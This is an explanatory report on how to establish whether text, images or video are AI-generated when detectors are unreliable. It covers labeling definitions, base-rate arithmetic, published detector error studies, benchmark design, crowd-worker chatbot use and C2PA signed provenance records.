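# Establishing whether content is AI-generated when detectors are unreliable

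## What the label means and why a detector cannot settle it

Generative AI models produce new text, images, sound or video, usually from a short written instruction. Their output can pass for human writing or for real photographs and recordings, so people increasingly have to establish whether a model made a given item. Teachers face this question with essays, journals with manuscripts, newsrooms with photographs and courts with exhibits.

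The quickest answer comes from a detector, software that scores an item as AI-generated or not from its content alone. Detectors have improved a lot, and on some material the best now make very few mistakes. On other material they fail often, or at a rate nobody has measured, and a person with a disputed item usually cannot tell which situation applies. Establishing origin then takes ordinary investigative work, which involves defining the label, gathering evidence from outside the content, and checking how often the resulting labels are wrong.

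### One photograph, three decisions

On 22 January 2026 Kristi Noem, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, posted a photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer whom federal agents had arrested over a protest at a church in St. Paul, Minnesota. Levy Armstrong looks calm in it. About half an hour later the White House posted a version in which she is weeping. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) reports that image searches found no earlier copy of the weeping version.

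The two public versions show that somebody altered the picture, but it is harder to tell whether they used AI. The Intercept ran the weeping version through SynthID, Google's system for finding hidden marks that its AI tools leave in images. The first test indicated that Google's AI had altered the picture, a later one indicated that it was authentic, and Google could not explain the discrepancy. IBTimes UK's *White House Photo Of ICE Protester Flagged By AI Detector* reported a positive result from a detector, while most of the detectors in The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) classified the picture as real. A White House spokesman answered criticism with "The memes will continue". NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* treated this as an admission, but the reply does not mention a tool.

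Three kinds of people have had to decide about this picture, and they need different facts. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, includes the photograph in its public monitor of AI incidents. To decide whether it belongs there, the OECD has to know whether an AI system was involved, because a retouch by hand would not count. OECD's *White House Uses AI to Alter Protester's Image, Sparking Misinformation Controversy* (2026) calls the picture "AI-altered" in its summary (itself marked as AI-generated) but "possibly AI-generated or AI-assisted" in the explanation below. Wrongly including a case inflates the monitor's count and falsely accuses a named publisher, while leaving out real cases makes the problem look smaller than it is.

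The judge's problem is different, because Levy Armstrong's lawyer, Jordan Kushner, cited the picture as proof of "nakedly obvious bad faith" in a filing that asked the court to modify the conditions of her release (*White House's AI-Edited Arrest Photo Comes Back to Bite Them in Court*, The New Republic). His argument depends on the fact that she was not crying, and it hardly matters whether the tears came from a generative model or from a person with an ordinary photo editor. The dangerous mistake here would be to take an altered picture as genuine. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence attorney interviewed by The Intercept, thought some people might read the tears as guilt. The reverse mistake, rejecting a genuine photograph as a fake, deprives one side of true evidence. *Cities Church Protest* (Combs, 2026) reported that the case was still open in November 2026, when the defence was asking the court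 to dismiss the charges.

A researcher building a test set needs to label this item under a rule written down beforehand, because the detectors' scores depend on the label. The New York Times treated the picture as a real image edited with AI, so a detector that returned "real" was counted as wrong. If somebody had painted the tears in by hand, those detectors would have been right that no AI was involved, but the test would still have marked them wrong. One bad label in a large test set barely changes a score, but repeating the same mistake across thousands of items can change which detector scores highest.

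### AI-generated, AI-edited, deepfake

An item is AI-generated if a generative model produced it. It is AI-edited if a person or a camera made it and a generative model then altered it. A deepfake is an AI-generated or manipulated image, recording or video that falsely appears to show real people, places or events. Unlike the other two labels, "deepfake" also depends on what the item leads a viewer to believe.

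Whether a picture counts as an AI image can depend on which definition is used. In late 2026, a photo circulated of Ro Khanna, a member of Congress from California, watching televised football with his father. The file carried an AI watermark. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) found that the mark was there because parts of the photo had been digitally altered to protect the family's privacy, and a version without AI later became available. The watermarked photo counts as an AI image if the definition covers any file with an AI watermark or any AI-edited image, but not if it covers only AI-generated images, because a camera recorded the scene. It is not a deepfake either, since blurring hides something without showing anything false. The weeping picture of Levy Armstrong also began as a camera image, and the edit changed only a small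 part of the frame, but it is a deepfake.

Text is harder to label because no visible boundary separates what a person wrote from what a model wrote. Santiago Schnell, a mathematical scientist, describes some of the ways the two can mix. One writer drafts an essay alone and has a model correct the grammar. Another takes a model's outline and writes every sentence. A third supplies the argument, receives a machine draft and rebuilds each paragraph. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) argues that there may be no single boundary, because such cases differ on several scales at once: who had the ideas, who chose the structure, who produced the words and who revised them. A university may reasonably care who had the ideas, while a publisher may care who produced the words.

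Whoever builds a data set has to label each of those histories "AI" or "human", and a detector trained on the data learns that person's rule. These rules differ. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, pooled 24 public collections of text and counted any human text that had passed through a language model as AI prose, even where the model had changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram, a widely used commercial detector, reports AI assistance only once the editing passes a threshold. Because the two definitions give the same documents different labels, the team did not score Pangram on them, which was fair. When two published accuracy figures for one detector disagree, it makes sense to check for a difference in labeling rules before assuming an error.

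### Resemblance, process and person

Even once "AI-generated" is defined, a detector addresses a narrower question than the one people usually want answered. Schnell separates several claims that a single score tends to merge: that the item resembles machine output, that a machine process made it, that a particular person used that process, and that the person broke a rule by doing so. Each claim needs evidence beyond what supports the one before it.

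Whether a text resembles AI writing and whether AI helped produce it are separate questions, as a 2023 experiment described by Schnell shows. Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays that non-native speakers had written for a language test. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. When the team had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%, so using AI had made them look more human. Several early detectors relied directly or indirectly on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text's words are for a language model to predict. AI text tends to be predictable, but so does text by people writing in a second language with a small vocabulary. Schnell warns against applying Liang's figures to current detectors, and cites a study of graduate admission tests in which purpose-built detectors separated human from ChatGPT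 essays almost perfectly, with no sign of bias against non-native writers.

His more general argument is mathematical. Imagine that every text comes from one of two sources, human or AI, equally likely beforehand, and that a perfect detector has the exact probability of each text $x$ under the human source, $P_H(x)$, and under the AI source, $P_A(x)$. The best it can do is to pick the more probable source, and it errs whenever the less probable one was at work. Adding up those errors over all texts gives the lowest error rate that any detector can reach:

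$$R_{\text{best}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x \min\{P_H(x), P_A(x)\} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_H, P_A)]$$

TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0, where the two sources produce the same texts with the same probabilities, to 1, where no text can come from both. At a distance of 0.9, the best possible detector is wrong 5% of the time. Better software cannot lower that rate, because the text does not contain the information it would need.

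The formula does not determine how large the overlap is. The 2026 results below suggest that it is tiny for long, unedited passages in English. Schnell's point is stronger for mixed texts and for the later claims in his chain. Even a detector that always identified how an item was made would not establish who ran the model or whether the rules allowed it. In the Levy Armstrong case, such a detector would have shown that AI made the tears, but not who added them. Overcoming the limit in the formula requires evidence beyond the finished item, such as a draft history, a signature attached when the file was created, or a student's answers to a teacher's questions about the essay.

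### How often a flag is right

An item's ground truth is its actual origin, which researchers seldom observe directly. They instead score other judgements against a reference label, the label that the best available evidence supports. A reference label can be wrong. Desai and colleagues, for example, ran several systems on 1,000 news articles published after the newest models came out, and used Pangram's verdicts as the reference. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged as AI-generated 0.5% of the 812 articles that Pangram had labelled human. Those may be Gemini's false alarms or Pangram's misses, and the team notes that nobody can independently verify who wrote the articles.

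Sensitivity is the share of AI-generated items that a method labels AI-generated, and specificity is the share of human-made items that it labels human-made. A false positive is a human-made item that the method flags as AI, so the false-positive rate is one minus the specificity. Prevalence is the share of all items in the population that are AI-generated. Sensitivity and specificity give the probability of each label for an item of known origin. Someone looking at a flagged item wants the probability that it is AI-generated, which also depends on the prevalence.

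Take 10,000 items, of which 5% are AI-generated, and a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. There are 500 AI items, and the detector flags 450 of them. There are 9,500 human-made items, and it wrongly flags 5% of those, which is 475. It has raised 925 flags, and 450 of them are correct, so a flag is right 49% of the time. In general, with prevalence $p$, sensitivity $Se$ and specificity $Sp$:

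$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{p \cdot Se}{p \cdot Se + (1-p)(1-Sp)}$$

The same detector's flags would be correct far more often in a population where AI-generated items were common. In Schnell's example, a detector correctly classifies 95% of AI-generated essays and 95% of human-written ones. If half of the essays are AI-generated, 95% of its flags are correct. If 1% are, only about 16% are correct.

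In the 5% population, a judge who relied on a flag would be wrong about half the time. A monitor that counted flags would report 925 AI-generated items when there are 500, an excess of 85%, although the total could be corrected if the error rates were known. A missing flag is fairly good evidence that an item is not AI-generated, because only 50 of the 9,075 unflagged items are AI-generated.

Specificity matters most when AI items are rare. Raising it from 95% to 99.98%, with everything else unchanged, cuts the 475 false flags to about two, so more than 99% of flags are correct. Much of the argument over whether to trust a detector is about which of these specificities it is closer to.

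### Where detectors stand in 2026

Some commercial detectors very rarely flag human writing, at least on some kinds of text. Desai and colleagues tested Pangram 4.1 on 9,687 English documents of reliably human authorship, and it flagged none. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given only a written instruction, flagged one. Each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. One member of the team works for Pangram's maker and another for Google DeepMind, but unrelated studies also found few false positives. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period expected to contain no AI text. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), both Pangram and its competitor GPTZero classified all 200 sampled human texts correctly. That last result is weaker than it sounds, because a detector with a true false-positive rate of 1.5% would still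 classify 200 human texts without error about one time in twenty.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that vendors advertise 99.98% accuracy for Pangram 3.0 on AI-generated text and 99.39% for GPTZero. These figures are not absurd for English prose written entirely by a model, but detectors become less reliable when the kind of text, the language or the generator changes.

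Detectors are less reliable when a person and a model both contributed to a text. In a smaller sample, Desai and colleagues found that the leading commercial detectors correctly labelled 96% to 99% of texts that were entirely AI-generated, but only 77% to 81% of those in which a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or polished the prose. Users who want to catch mixed cases can count a detector's "mixed" verdicts as AI, but this produces more false positives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero and Pangram rarely labelled them "AI", but GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the study also counted its "mixed" labels and accepted its less confident verdicts.

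Detectors also become less reliable as new generators appear. Many detectors learn from large collections of labelled human and machine text, and others compute how probable the wording is under a known model. Tewari (2025), in *It's starting to look like we'll never come up with a good way…*, explains that the collections go out of date as new models appear, and the probability tests break down when the model is unknown or proprietary. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, measured this decline by having 23 language models, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite scientific abstracts that a journal had published between 2009 and 2018. Pangram 3.3.2 flagged 1 of 5,000 original abstracts. Depending on the model, it missed from 6.5% of the rewrites (OpenAI's GPT-5) to 79.8% (Muse-Glimmer,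 an open model from Meta). Pangram retired that version in September 2026, so these figures don't describe its current product.

At those rates, if all 500 AI items in the worked example came from Muse-Glimmer, the detector would raise about 103 flags, and about 101 would be right. An editor could rely on any single flag, but a monitor that counted flags would underestimate the number of AI items by a factor of about five. Nakajima and Mizuno also point out that authors have to contest wrong flags, while reviewers and editors deal with the consequences of missed ones. Adding detectors did not solve the problem. When the researchers ran 23 of their own detectors side by side, each set to flag 1% of human abstracts, 11.9% of the human abstracts were flagged by at least one.

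Detector performance is least well documented for languages other than English. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports a sensitivity of 71% for Pangram 4 and 36% for an open detector on its non-English benchmark. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, tested five freely downloadable, English-trained detectors on Kazakh passages that provably predate ChatGPT. One flagged 81.4% of them. If 5% of submissions were machine-written, 97% of that detector's flags and 93% of another's would fall on honest writers. With thresholds reset to flag about 1% of human passages, none of the five caught more than 1.3% of the machine text. A detector that Ozaman built for Kazakh flagged 0.9% of human passages and caught 85.2% of text from the generators it had trained on, though Ozaman chose its settings with the test results in view. Machine-written Kazakh is evidently detectable,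 but a school that downloads an English-trained detector cannot tell from its scores how badly it performs on another language.

### An audit with posts from before the models

To count false positives, a researcher needs items that are certainly human-made. *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems* (Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues, ICWSM, 2026) tested research detectors, but not commercial products, on social media comments posted on or before 1 January 2019. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, later that year, so these comments are very unlikely to be machine-written, and any flag on them counts as a false positive. The comments were in English and came from political news videos and political forums. The study kept only those longer than 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) because shorter ones produced more errors.

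The share of early comments that each detector flagged, in per cent, was as follows.

| Detector | CNN videos | MSNBC videos | Fox News videos | Democratic forum | Republican forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIDAR | 13.9 | 16.9 | 14.8 | 17.9 | 11.2 |
| RADAR | 66.0 | 69.2 | 65.6 | 62.5 | 40.0 |
| Ghostbuster | 17.3 | 21.4 | 18.6 | 13.3 | 18.1 |
| Binoculars | – | – | – | 15.2 | 14.6 |

All of these figures should be close to zero. The team had tuned RAIDAR and Ghostbuster to a false-positive rate of 1% on the data sets the tools came with, but on ordinary political comments both produced at least ten times that rate. This may be the paper's most useful result for anyone reading a vendor's specificity figure, because it shows that the figure depends on the test material as much as on the tool. The tables label the comments "2019", which seems inconsistent with the stated cutoff at the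 start of that year. Even so, it is hard to believe that machines wrote a tenth of Reddit's political comments in 2019.

Dutta and colleagues also conclude that the detectors are slightly more likely to flag liberal posts than conservative ones, but the evidence is uneven. RADAR flagged far more comments in the Democratic forum than in the Republican one, and RAIDAR somewhat more. Binoculars showed almost no difference, and Ghostbuster flagged more in the Republican forum. On YouTube, the claim rests on a comparison of MSNBC with Fox News. CNN, which the team also classes as liberal, had rates near or below Fox's, and most of the gaps between channels are within the margins of error. A cautious reading is that false positives vary a good deal from one community to another, and the direction depends on the detector. For instance, RADAR flagged 72.9% of comments in a forum devoted to posts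 by Black Twitter users, while RAIDAR flagged 8.7%, its lowest figure for any forum.

RAIDAR flagged 23% of the Democratic forum's comments from 2024. Someone monitoring the forum without the earlier baseline of 18% could go badly wrong by treating the 23% as a measurement of AI content.

### Images, video and sound

Image detectors have done worse in tests. In spring 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, submitted 15 authentic photographs of the war between the US and Iran, from outlets such as Reuters and The New York Times, to five detection tools. On average, the tools called the photographs AI-generated 13.33% of the time (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026, *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*). ScamAI was wrong on six of the 15 and ZeroGPT on three, while Hive and Sightengine made no such errors. With only 15 photographs, one mistake changes a tool's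 error rate by almost seven percentage points, so the ranking of the tools is uncertain.

NewsGuard then had AI models edit the same photographs. For the light edits, it asked the models to improve the lighting and blur the background, much like the edit to Khanna's picture. Individual detectors labeled 27% to 93% of these images as AI. The companies' explanations suggest that they mean different things by the label. ScamAI's co-founder said that its system classes any real image with an AI filter as manipulated, while Sightengine's founder said that its base model is meant to detect fully generated or heavily edited images. When the edits changed what the picture meant, by adding smoke or a missile strike, Sightengine flagged only five of 15. The tools disagreed on 35 of the 45 images, so checking a second tool would often have left a user more confused.

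The harm a false positive can do was already visible during that war. Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted a video of himself in a café to rebut rumours of his death, and users circulated a Hive result giving a 96.9% probability that it was AI-generated. Comparison with other pictures of the café confirmed that the video was authentic. Blachez and colleagues suspect that a filter or light edit had blurred the background.

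The New York Times ran more than 1,000 scans on over a dozen tools and found them better at recognising real images than fake ones, and better with sound than with pictures. Most of the tools missed AI alterations to real photographs, the category that includes Levy Armstrong's picture. Video detectors, like text detectors, have trouble with new generators. *DF26* (2026), a benchmark of fake public-speaking videos, notes that detectors with strong scores on older collections often fail on unseen generators.

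### The evidence that remains

A detector's score can still be one item of evidence, weighted by its error rates on similar material. Other evidence has to come from elsewhere, and the Levy Armstrong photograph has some of nearly every kind. The strongest kind is known origin, where a researcher generated the item for a test, the item predates capable models, or, as here, somebody published the unaltered original first. Provenance records are information about an item's origin that a tool or camera attaches at creation, as signed metadata or a watermark. SynthID's contradictory answers show that these can fail too. An admission is a statement by the maker or publisher that AI was used. The White House's reply comes close to one, but a careful coder would still hesitate to count it.

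Forensic cues are features of the content or the file that are more common in synthetic items than in genuine ones, or the reverse. NOTUS saw no mark on the weeping picture that would have shown it was synthetic. People therefore have to weigh other evidence, such as the video of the arrest that Levy Armstrong released, according to the Associated Press (2026), and Kushner's statement that he was present and she was not crying. Careful people can interpret the same evidence differently, so studies give their coders written rules, called a codebook, and measure how often the coders agree.

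## Items whose origin is known because they were made for the test or predate the models

Some items need no coders because the researcher already knows where they came from. The researcher can generate an item and record the model, the prompt and the date, or choose an item older than any model that could have made it. The older items are called dated controls, such as the social media comments from before 2019 in the audit by Dutta and colleagues. A researcher needs both kinds to measure a detector's sensitivity on generated items and its specificity on dated controls.

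### Building a test set

*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 image detectors on 100 pictures, 79 fake and 21 real.

The builder's choice of generators can determine the result in advance. The Pangram version that Nakajima and Mizuno tested caught most of one model's rewritten abstracts and missed most of another's. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected 200 photographs of the kind people submit in civil disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food, and used six generators to imitate each one. Four general-purpose AI models caught, on average, only 5.9% of the pictures from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image, so a test without that generator would have overstated their accuracy. Deshmukh and colleagues drew their fakes from more than twenty sources, including face-swapping apps, video generators and a phone's built-in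 AI photo editor. Roca, Postiglione and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics*, used 250 images from each of 43 generators, and argue that a few samples from many generators make a better test than millions from a few.

How often a detector misses AI text depends as much on the prompt as on the model. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* used Gemini 3 Flash to produce new versions of 306 research abstracts published between 2013 and 2015. The detector Pangram missed 2.6% of the abstracts the model wrote fresh from the article, but 35.6% of those it made by reworking the existing abstract. A collection that labelled both kinds "AI" and kept no prompts could give almost any miss rate between those figures, depending on the mix.

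The AI items should also match the human ones in topic, length and format. Otherwise a detector can score well by separating topics, for example when the human texts are about theology and the machine texts about chemistry. Rewriting the same abstracts keeps the topic the same. For photographs, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each real picture, including flaws such as poor lighting, and used the description as the prompt for all six generators. The match was still uneven because one generator cut off prompts longer than 1,024 characters. Four of the generators also returned squares of exactly 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. If such files are left at their original size, a detector can succeed by checking the dimensions.

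Size is one of several ways a label can leak. Deshmukh and colleagues gave every image a neutral name (001.jpg, 002.jpg and so on), removed revealing metadata and kept the answers in a separate file, because some of the systems they tested, general-purpose models that accept images, can read file names. The data set's download page, *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh and Deshmukh, 2026), describes separate folders for the labelled originals, the neutrally named copies and the records of origin. Compression can also leak the label if the real pictures in a set are JPEG files and the synthetic ones are not. A detector may even learn to recognise the collection that the real pictures came from. To guard against this, McConvey, Ebrahimi and colleagues, in *A Benchmark & Dataset for Detecting AI-Manipulated Visual Evidence*, took their surveillance images from two collections.

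Text can also contain stray material. In the study of admissions essays discussed below, the researchers removed leftover formatting, headers and copied essay questions from about 37,000 essays before the final detector run. The detectors' labels changed for 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to non-AI. The cleaning left the applicants' own sentences intact, apart from a few accidental changes that the researchers reversed by hand.

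### What the register can and cannot vouch for

For each item, the builder should record the model and version, the prompt, the date and any later editing. McConvey and colleagues release most of this with their images, along with the collection each source photograph came from and the type of change made. Recording these details when the item is generated is easier than reconstructing them afterwards, as the VendorBench register shows.

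Deshmukh and colleagues sorted their 79 fakes into 21 source groups and checked each group against public evidence about the platform or data set behind it. They count 15 groups as verified, including OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo. Four are partly verified, meaning that the platform exists but the exact model or generation run is uncertain. Two are opaque, with no identifiable generator. The team kept the opaque images because people who check images often face fakes from unknown tools.

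That is a reasonable aim, but it weakens the claim that the images' origin is known. Without a record of generation, the label "fake" rests on someone's judgement about the picture or where it was found. A detector that disagrees with the label on an opaque image may be right. Scoring those groups separately would have been better, because readers could then see whether the ranking of detectors depends on them.

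The team calls the set a diagnostic stress test and says that 100 images are far too few to train a detector or estimate its accuracy in the field. Several source groups contain only one or two images, and the team ran each detector once and calculated no margins of error.

The test is limited most by having only 21 real photographs. Three commercial detectors (Hive, Sightengine and TruthScan) flagged none of them, but a detector that wrongly flags 13% of genuine photographs would still have about a one in twenty chance of the same result. The unequal split also distorts simple accuracy, because a program that always answered "fake" would be right on 79% of the set. One of the tested models, GLM-5.2, came close to doing this. It flagged all 21 real photographs and still scored 71%.

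A set like this also goes out of date. Roca and colleagues plan regular additions, and they took few items per generator partly so that they could keep adding items from generators that work only through a website. The small samples also make the set less useful as training data. The licence forbids training on it, but the team says it cannot stop detector companies from doing so, and therefore advises buyers not to use the benchmark to compare commercial products. Anyone choosing a product needs to test it on some items that have never been public.

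### Test items are cleaner than circulating ones

Items generated for a test usually come straight from the model, while the images that monitors and courts see have been through messaging apps, screenshots and social networks. Roca and colleagues note that circulating media are often heavily compressed, resized or cropped, and that some people deliberately lower the quality to hide traces of AI. Pagon and colleagues (2026) begin their audit by observing that detectors with good benchmark scores routinely fail on material in circulation. VendorBench-100 partly reflects these conditions, since 78 of its 100 images measure 256 pixels or less on the longer side.

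In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, researchers ran their Gemini rewrites of abstracts through Undetectable AI, a commercial "humanizer" that rephrases text to evade detectors. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, this raised the share of rewrites that Pangram missed from 13.5% to 96.6%, and the share that GPTZero missed from 38.4% to 96.1%. The study did not check whether the altered abstracts still made scientific sense, so some might have been useless to a real author. Still, a detector's sensitivity on unaltered AI output is a poor guide to how well it catches text whose author tried to hide the use of AI.

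Collecting text in a controlled setting makes its origin certain, but people may behave differently there. To get survey answers of known origin for *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) randomly told 88 student volunteers to use or not to use a language model. The students' behaviour was unlike what the researchers wanted to detect. They didn't browse other websites during the survey, whereas online participants often do, and some handed in the model's long answers uncut, which made them easy to spot.

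Roca and colleagues also include real cases that journalists and human rights groups had sent to forensic experts. Nobody knows the origin of these images for certain, so the labels are "likely-manipulated", "likely-authentic" and "inconsistent". However, the images have the flaws of real cases. A sensible evaluation reports separate scores for items of known origin and for real cases.

### Essays from before ChatGPT

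The clearest use of older text as a control is in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, which covers 7,462 applications to a US master's programme in public policy between 2020 and 2025. Each applicant wrote at least five essays of roughly 250 to 500 words. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, one day before that year's deadline, so the researchers treated all essays from 2020 to 2022 as human and counted every detector flag on them as a false positive.

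GPTZero labels a text "AI", "mixed" or "human" and gives a confidence level. Pangram uses similar labels without a confidence level. The researchers could therefore count false positives under several definitions of "AI use". The table gives the percentage of essays flagged and of applicants with at least one flagged essay.

| What counts as AI | Essays 2020 | Essays 2021 | Essays 2022 | Applicants 2020 | Applicants 2021 | Applicants 2022 |
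|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| GPTZero "AI", any confidence | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", high confidence | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 4.7 | 6.8 |
| Pangram "AI" | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Pangram "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 11.9 |

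Counting "mixed" labels raises the false-positive rate more than accepting lower confidence does. For GPTZero, accepting any confidence level adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the share of essays labeled "AI", while counting high-confidence "mixed" labels adds between 0.5 and 0.7. The rates per applicant are higher than the rates per essay because each applicant has five or more essays that could be wrongly flagged. A rate of 2.8% per essay gives 13% for an applicant with five essays if errors are independent, close to the 11.9% in the table. A university that investigated everyone with even one "AI" or "mixed" label from Pangram would have investigated about one in eight of its 2022 applicants. The researchers therefore kept only the two definitions whose false-positive rate per applicant averaged below 1%, GPTZero's high-confidence "AI" and Pangram's "AI".

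Pangram's rate for "AI" or "mixed" rose from 7.2% of applicants in 2021 to 11.9% in 2022, too large a jump to put down to chance, and GPTZero's rates rose as well. The researchers assume that applicants made negligible use of the language models that existed before ChatGPT, but they may slightly underestimate that use for 2022. If some of those applicants did use an earlier writing tool, some of the "false" positives were correct and the detectors are better than the table suggests. The applicant pool may also have changed, since the programme had dropped its test-score requirement in 2020 and 2021 and then brought it back. The figures for 2020 and 2021 seem the safer baseline.

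Old essays contain no AI text, so they cannot be used to measure how much AI use a detector misses. The researchers say that they cannot estimate this for their applicants and that their count of AI users is probably too low. In 2025, GPTZero labeled at least one essay "AI" with high confidence for 56.1% of applicants, while Pangram labeled at least one "AI" for 45.9%. Both detectors had false-positive rates near or below 1% on the old essays, so false positives cannot explain the ten-point gap unless those rates have since risen sharply. Either Pangram misses AI essays that GPTZero catches, or the two companies define the boundary between "AI" and "mixed" differently. Testing both detectors on new essays generated from the same questions would help to separate these explanations, but only for the models and prompts that the researchers tried.

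### When later writing stands in for human writing

An earlier cut-off date makes the label "human" more reliable but the material less like what people write now, so studies have chosen different dates. Dutta and colleagues stopped at the start of 2019, before GPT-2. *Synthetic Sources?* used texts published before 2022, as do studies of web content that use older crawls as controls. McConvey and colleagues applied a similar cut-off to photographs, using public collections that had all appeared by 2020.

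Writing habits have changed since the pre-model texts were written, partly because of the models. Xu and Malkin cite research showing that people have become more likely to use words that chatbots favour, such as "delve". If detectors respond to those words, a false-positive rate measured on text from 2015 will be too low for people writing in 2026, and a larger sample of 2015 text would not reveal the error.

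Recent writing is hard to use as a human sample because nobody can be sure that it is human. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested Pangram and GPTZero on published abstracts in four fields from two periods. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Of the 336 from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. The researchers decline to call these false positives because the abstracts' authors may have used AI. Treating the recent abstracts as human would put Pangram's specificity at 85%, compared with 100% on the older ones.

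They do, however, interpret the differences between fields as a sign that detectors treat disciplines unevenly. Pangram flagged 26.6% of the recent theology abstracts and 2.1% of the recent chemistry abstracts. But it flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts, which makes that interpretation doubtful. Theological prose itself does not seem to trigger Pangram. Something about theology abstracts changed in the intervening decade, most likely because of AI assistance, though a shift in academic style could account for part of the change.

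### Crowd workers who use chatbots

Researchers who need human text often pay for it on crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. In June 2023 Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether workers still did the writing themselves. They repeated an older Mechanical Turk task, summarising medical abstracts, and received 46 usable summaries. To classify these, they trained a model on 320 summaries that ChatGPT had produced from the same instructions and on the workers' summaries from the original study. The original summaries could serve as human-written controls because the study was published in 2019, before ChatGPT existed.

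The classifier labelled 21 of the 46 new summaries as synthetic at its normal threshold and 15 at a very strict one, which gives the study's estimate of 33% to 46%. Keystroke records gave these labels some support, since workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything and the classifier labelled all five human. With so few summaries, the true share of synthetic ones could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 61%.

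A month later Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, found a similar rate of language model use on Prolific, an estimated 33% to 35% among 168 workers. In a second round with 720 people, the estimate fell from 27.6% to 15.9% when the researchers asked workers not to use language models and showed the abstract as an image that they could not copy. Disabling copy and paste makes cheating harder, but it also removes one of the best signs of it.

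Later measurements differ widely. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran a short survey about drones and privacy and used pasting behaviour and the style of the answers to estimate AI use. Their estimates were under 10% on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. The groups had about 50 people each, and Xu and Malkin acknowledge that they had no ground truth, but the gap between the platforms is still far too wide to be sampling error.

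Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used chat histories instead of a detector to identify AI use. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly, and matched the timing of the conversations to the workers' 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of the submissions, and the share did not grow over time. Another AI model classified which conversations counted as help, and its classifications matched those of human readers reasonably well on a sample of 100 submissions.

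The 1% and the 33% are compatible because Sehgal and colleagues' 1% covers every kind of study, including multiple-choice questionnaires, while the 33% comes from summarising medical abstracts, which is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot. Commissioning human essays for a detector benchmark is much closer to the second case, so the 1% is not reassuring there. The 1% may also be too low, since three quarters of the workers used other AI services more than once a month and the researchers could not see those conversations. But choosing only regular ChatGPT users probably pushed it up.

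In the same records, 21 workers, 5% of the group, produced 64% of the assisted submissions, so limiting how many items each person may contribute would reduce contamination in a collection of human text. Researchers had approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 decided cases in which the instructions plainly forbade AI. Passing the original study's quality checks is therefore almost no evidence that a person wrote a submission.

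## Reading provenance records: signed metadata and watermarks

A researcher who generates a test picture can write down which model made it. For a picture from elsewhere, the closest substitute is a provenance record, which can be signed metadata, an unsigned metadata field or a watermark in the content. A record that passes its checks is usually stronger evidence than a detector's score. But files often lose their records before they reach the person checking them, and even an accurate record can mislead someone who reads too much into it.

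### How a signed record works

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose backers include news organisations, social media platforms and developers of AI tools. C2PA calls its records Content Credentials. Its technical specification, *Content Credentials*, illustrates them with a photograph from a camera that supports the standard.

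The camera writes a set of statements about the picture, called assertions, such as which device took it. One of them contains a hash, a short code that the camera computes from the picture's data. Any change to the picture changes the code, and finding another picture with the same code is practically impossible. The camera lists the assertions in a document called the claim and signs it with a secret key. Only the holder of that key can produce the signature, but anyone can verify it with the matching public key. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, which the camera embeds in the image file.

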